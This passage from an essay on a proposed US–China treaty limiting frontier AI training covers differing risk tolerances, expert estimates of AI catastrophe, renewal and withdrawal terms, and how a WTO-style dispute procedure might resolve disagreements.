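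Part of the difference may come from whose lives governments count. The world has about 24 times as many people as the United States and about six times as many as China. If the benefits went mainly to Americans, an American government that counted every life equally would accept only about one twenty-fourth of the risk that it would accept if it counted only American lives. A government could also give weight to future generations, or to patients who will die waiting for a cure that AI might find.

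Governments may even disagree about which outcomes the treaty's rule should cover. Finke wants it to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and "catastrophic societal developments". Many Americans would include a lasting dictatorship run with AI, while China's leaders would be more likely to include the collapse of Party rule.

Experts also disagree widely on the factual question of how large the risk is. Scher and colleagues report that many put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues call even 10 percent unacceptable. Most people would probably agree, but the treaty's members would be arguing about much smaller probabilities, where agreement is harder to reach.

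### Disputes that end and disputes that return

The treaty can leave some of these disagreements open. Members can agree to limit training for different reasons, as in what Sunstein calls incompletely theorised agreements. They can also go on judging each other's surveillance and censorship as they do now. People under surveillance will suffer as a result, but the treaty can still work.

Negotiators can settle other disagreements by trading. Access to models, chip supplies, the number of inspections and the length of notice all come in amounts, so negotiators can give a little of one for a little of another. The asylum clause is harder to trade, because a government that returned an informant in exchange for chips would look disgraceful to its own citizens. But negotiators may be able to replace it with a milder version involving a third country.

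Members will keep disagreeing about how much risk is acceptable and what aims later systems should have. An agreement on chips can last for years, but each improvement in safety gives the less cautious side a new reason to demand higher limits, and members have to decide what each new kind of model may do. These are also the disputes that one side could lose permanently. Members who expect to lose at the next renewal therefore have a reason to start preparing for the end of the treaty now, whatever they promised when they signed.

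Under Finke's recommendation, such a renewal would come after five years. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The members would have to approve these conditions, so the organisation couldn't impose a standard that was too strict or too lax. If the members couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Any member could also leave over extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Finke includes this right mainly because a country outside the treaty might catch up, and he would drop the right if no such country existed.

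### Can a procedure settle what the parties can't?

Accepting how a decision was made often leads people to accept the decision itself, even when they think it is morally wrong. The World Trade Organization shows that countries as different as the United States and China can do this too. Its rules let a country restrict trade when necessary to protect public morals, without defining those morals. In 2007 the United States challenged Chinese rules that allowed only certain state-approved companies to import books and films. China replied that these companies checked imports for harmful content. In 2009 the judges ruled that the restriction on importers wasn't necessary, because officials could do the checking themselves. They didn't decide whether China was right to censor. China changed some of its rules but kept its censorship.

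An AI treaty could borrow this method. A panel could ask whether a training run exceeded the limit, or whether a less intrusive inspection would have worked as well, without having to approve of any country's government. This would work well for many disputes over permitted uses and inspection.

A procedure works less well when a party doubts it. The United States came to believe that the World Trade Organization's appeal judges were exceeding their powers, and it then brought the appeal body to a halt. In an AI treaty, doubts would begin with the choice of experts. Many Chinese specialists work for state institutions, and many American ones work for AI companies or own shares in them, so each side could dismiss a verdict it disliked as biased. A council with five experts from each country might split evenly.

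The result would then depend on the treaty's default when governments disagree. Under Finke's plan, the limits lapse unless the members extend them, so a government that wants to resume training only has to withhold its consent. Under the Institute's draft, the limits stay until both powers agree to raise them, which gives the more cautious government the advantage. The two powers would have to choose between these rules before signing, when each could already guess which rule it would later want.
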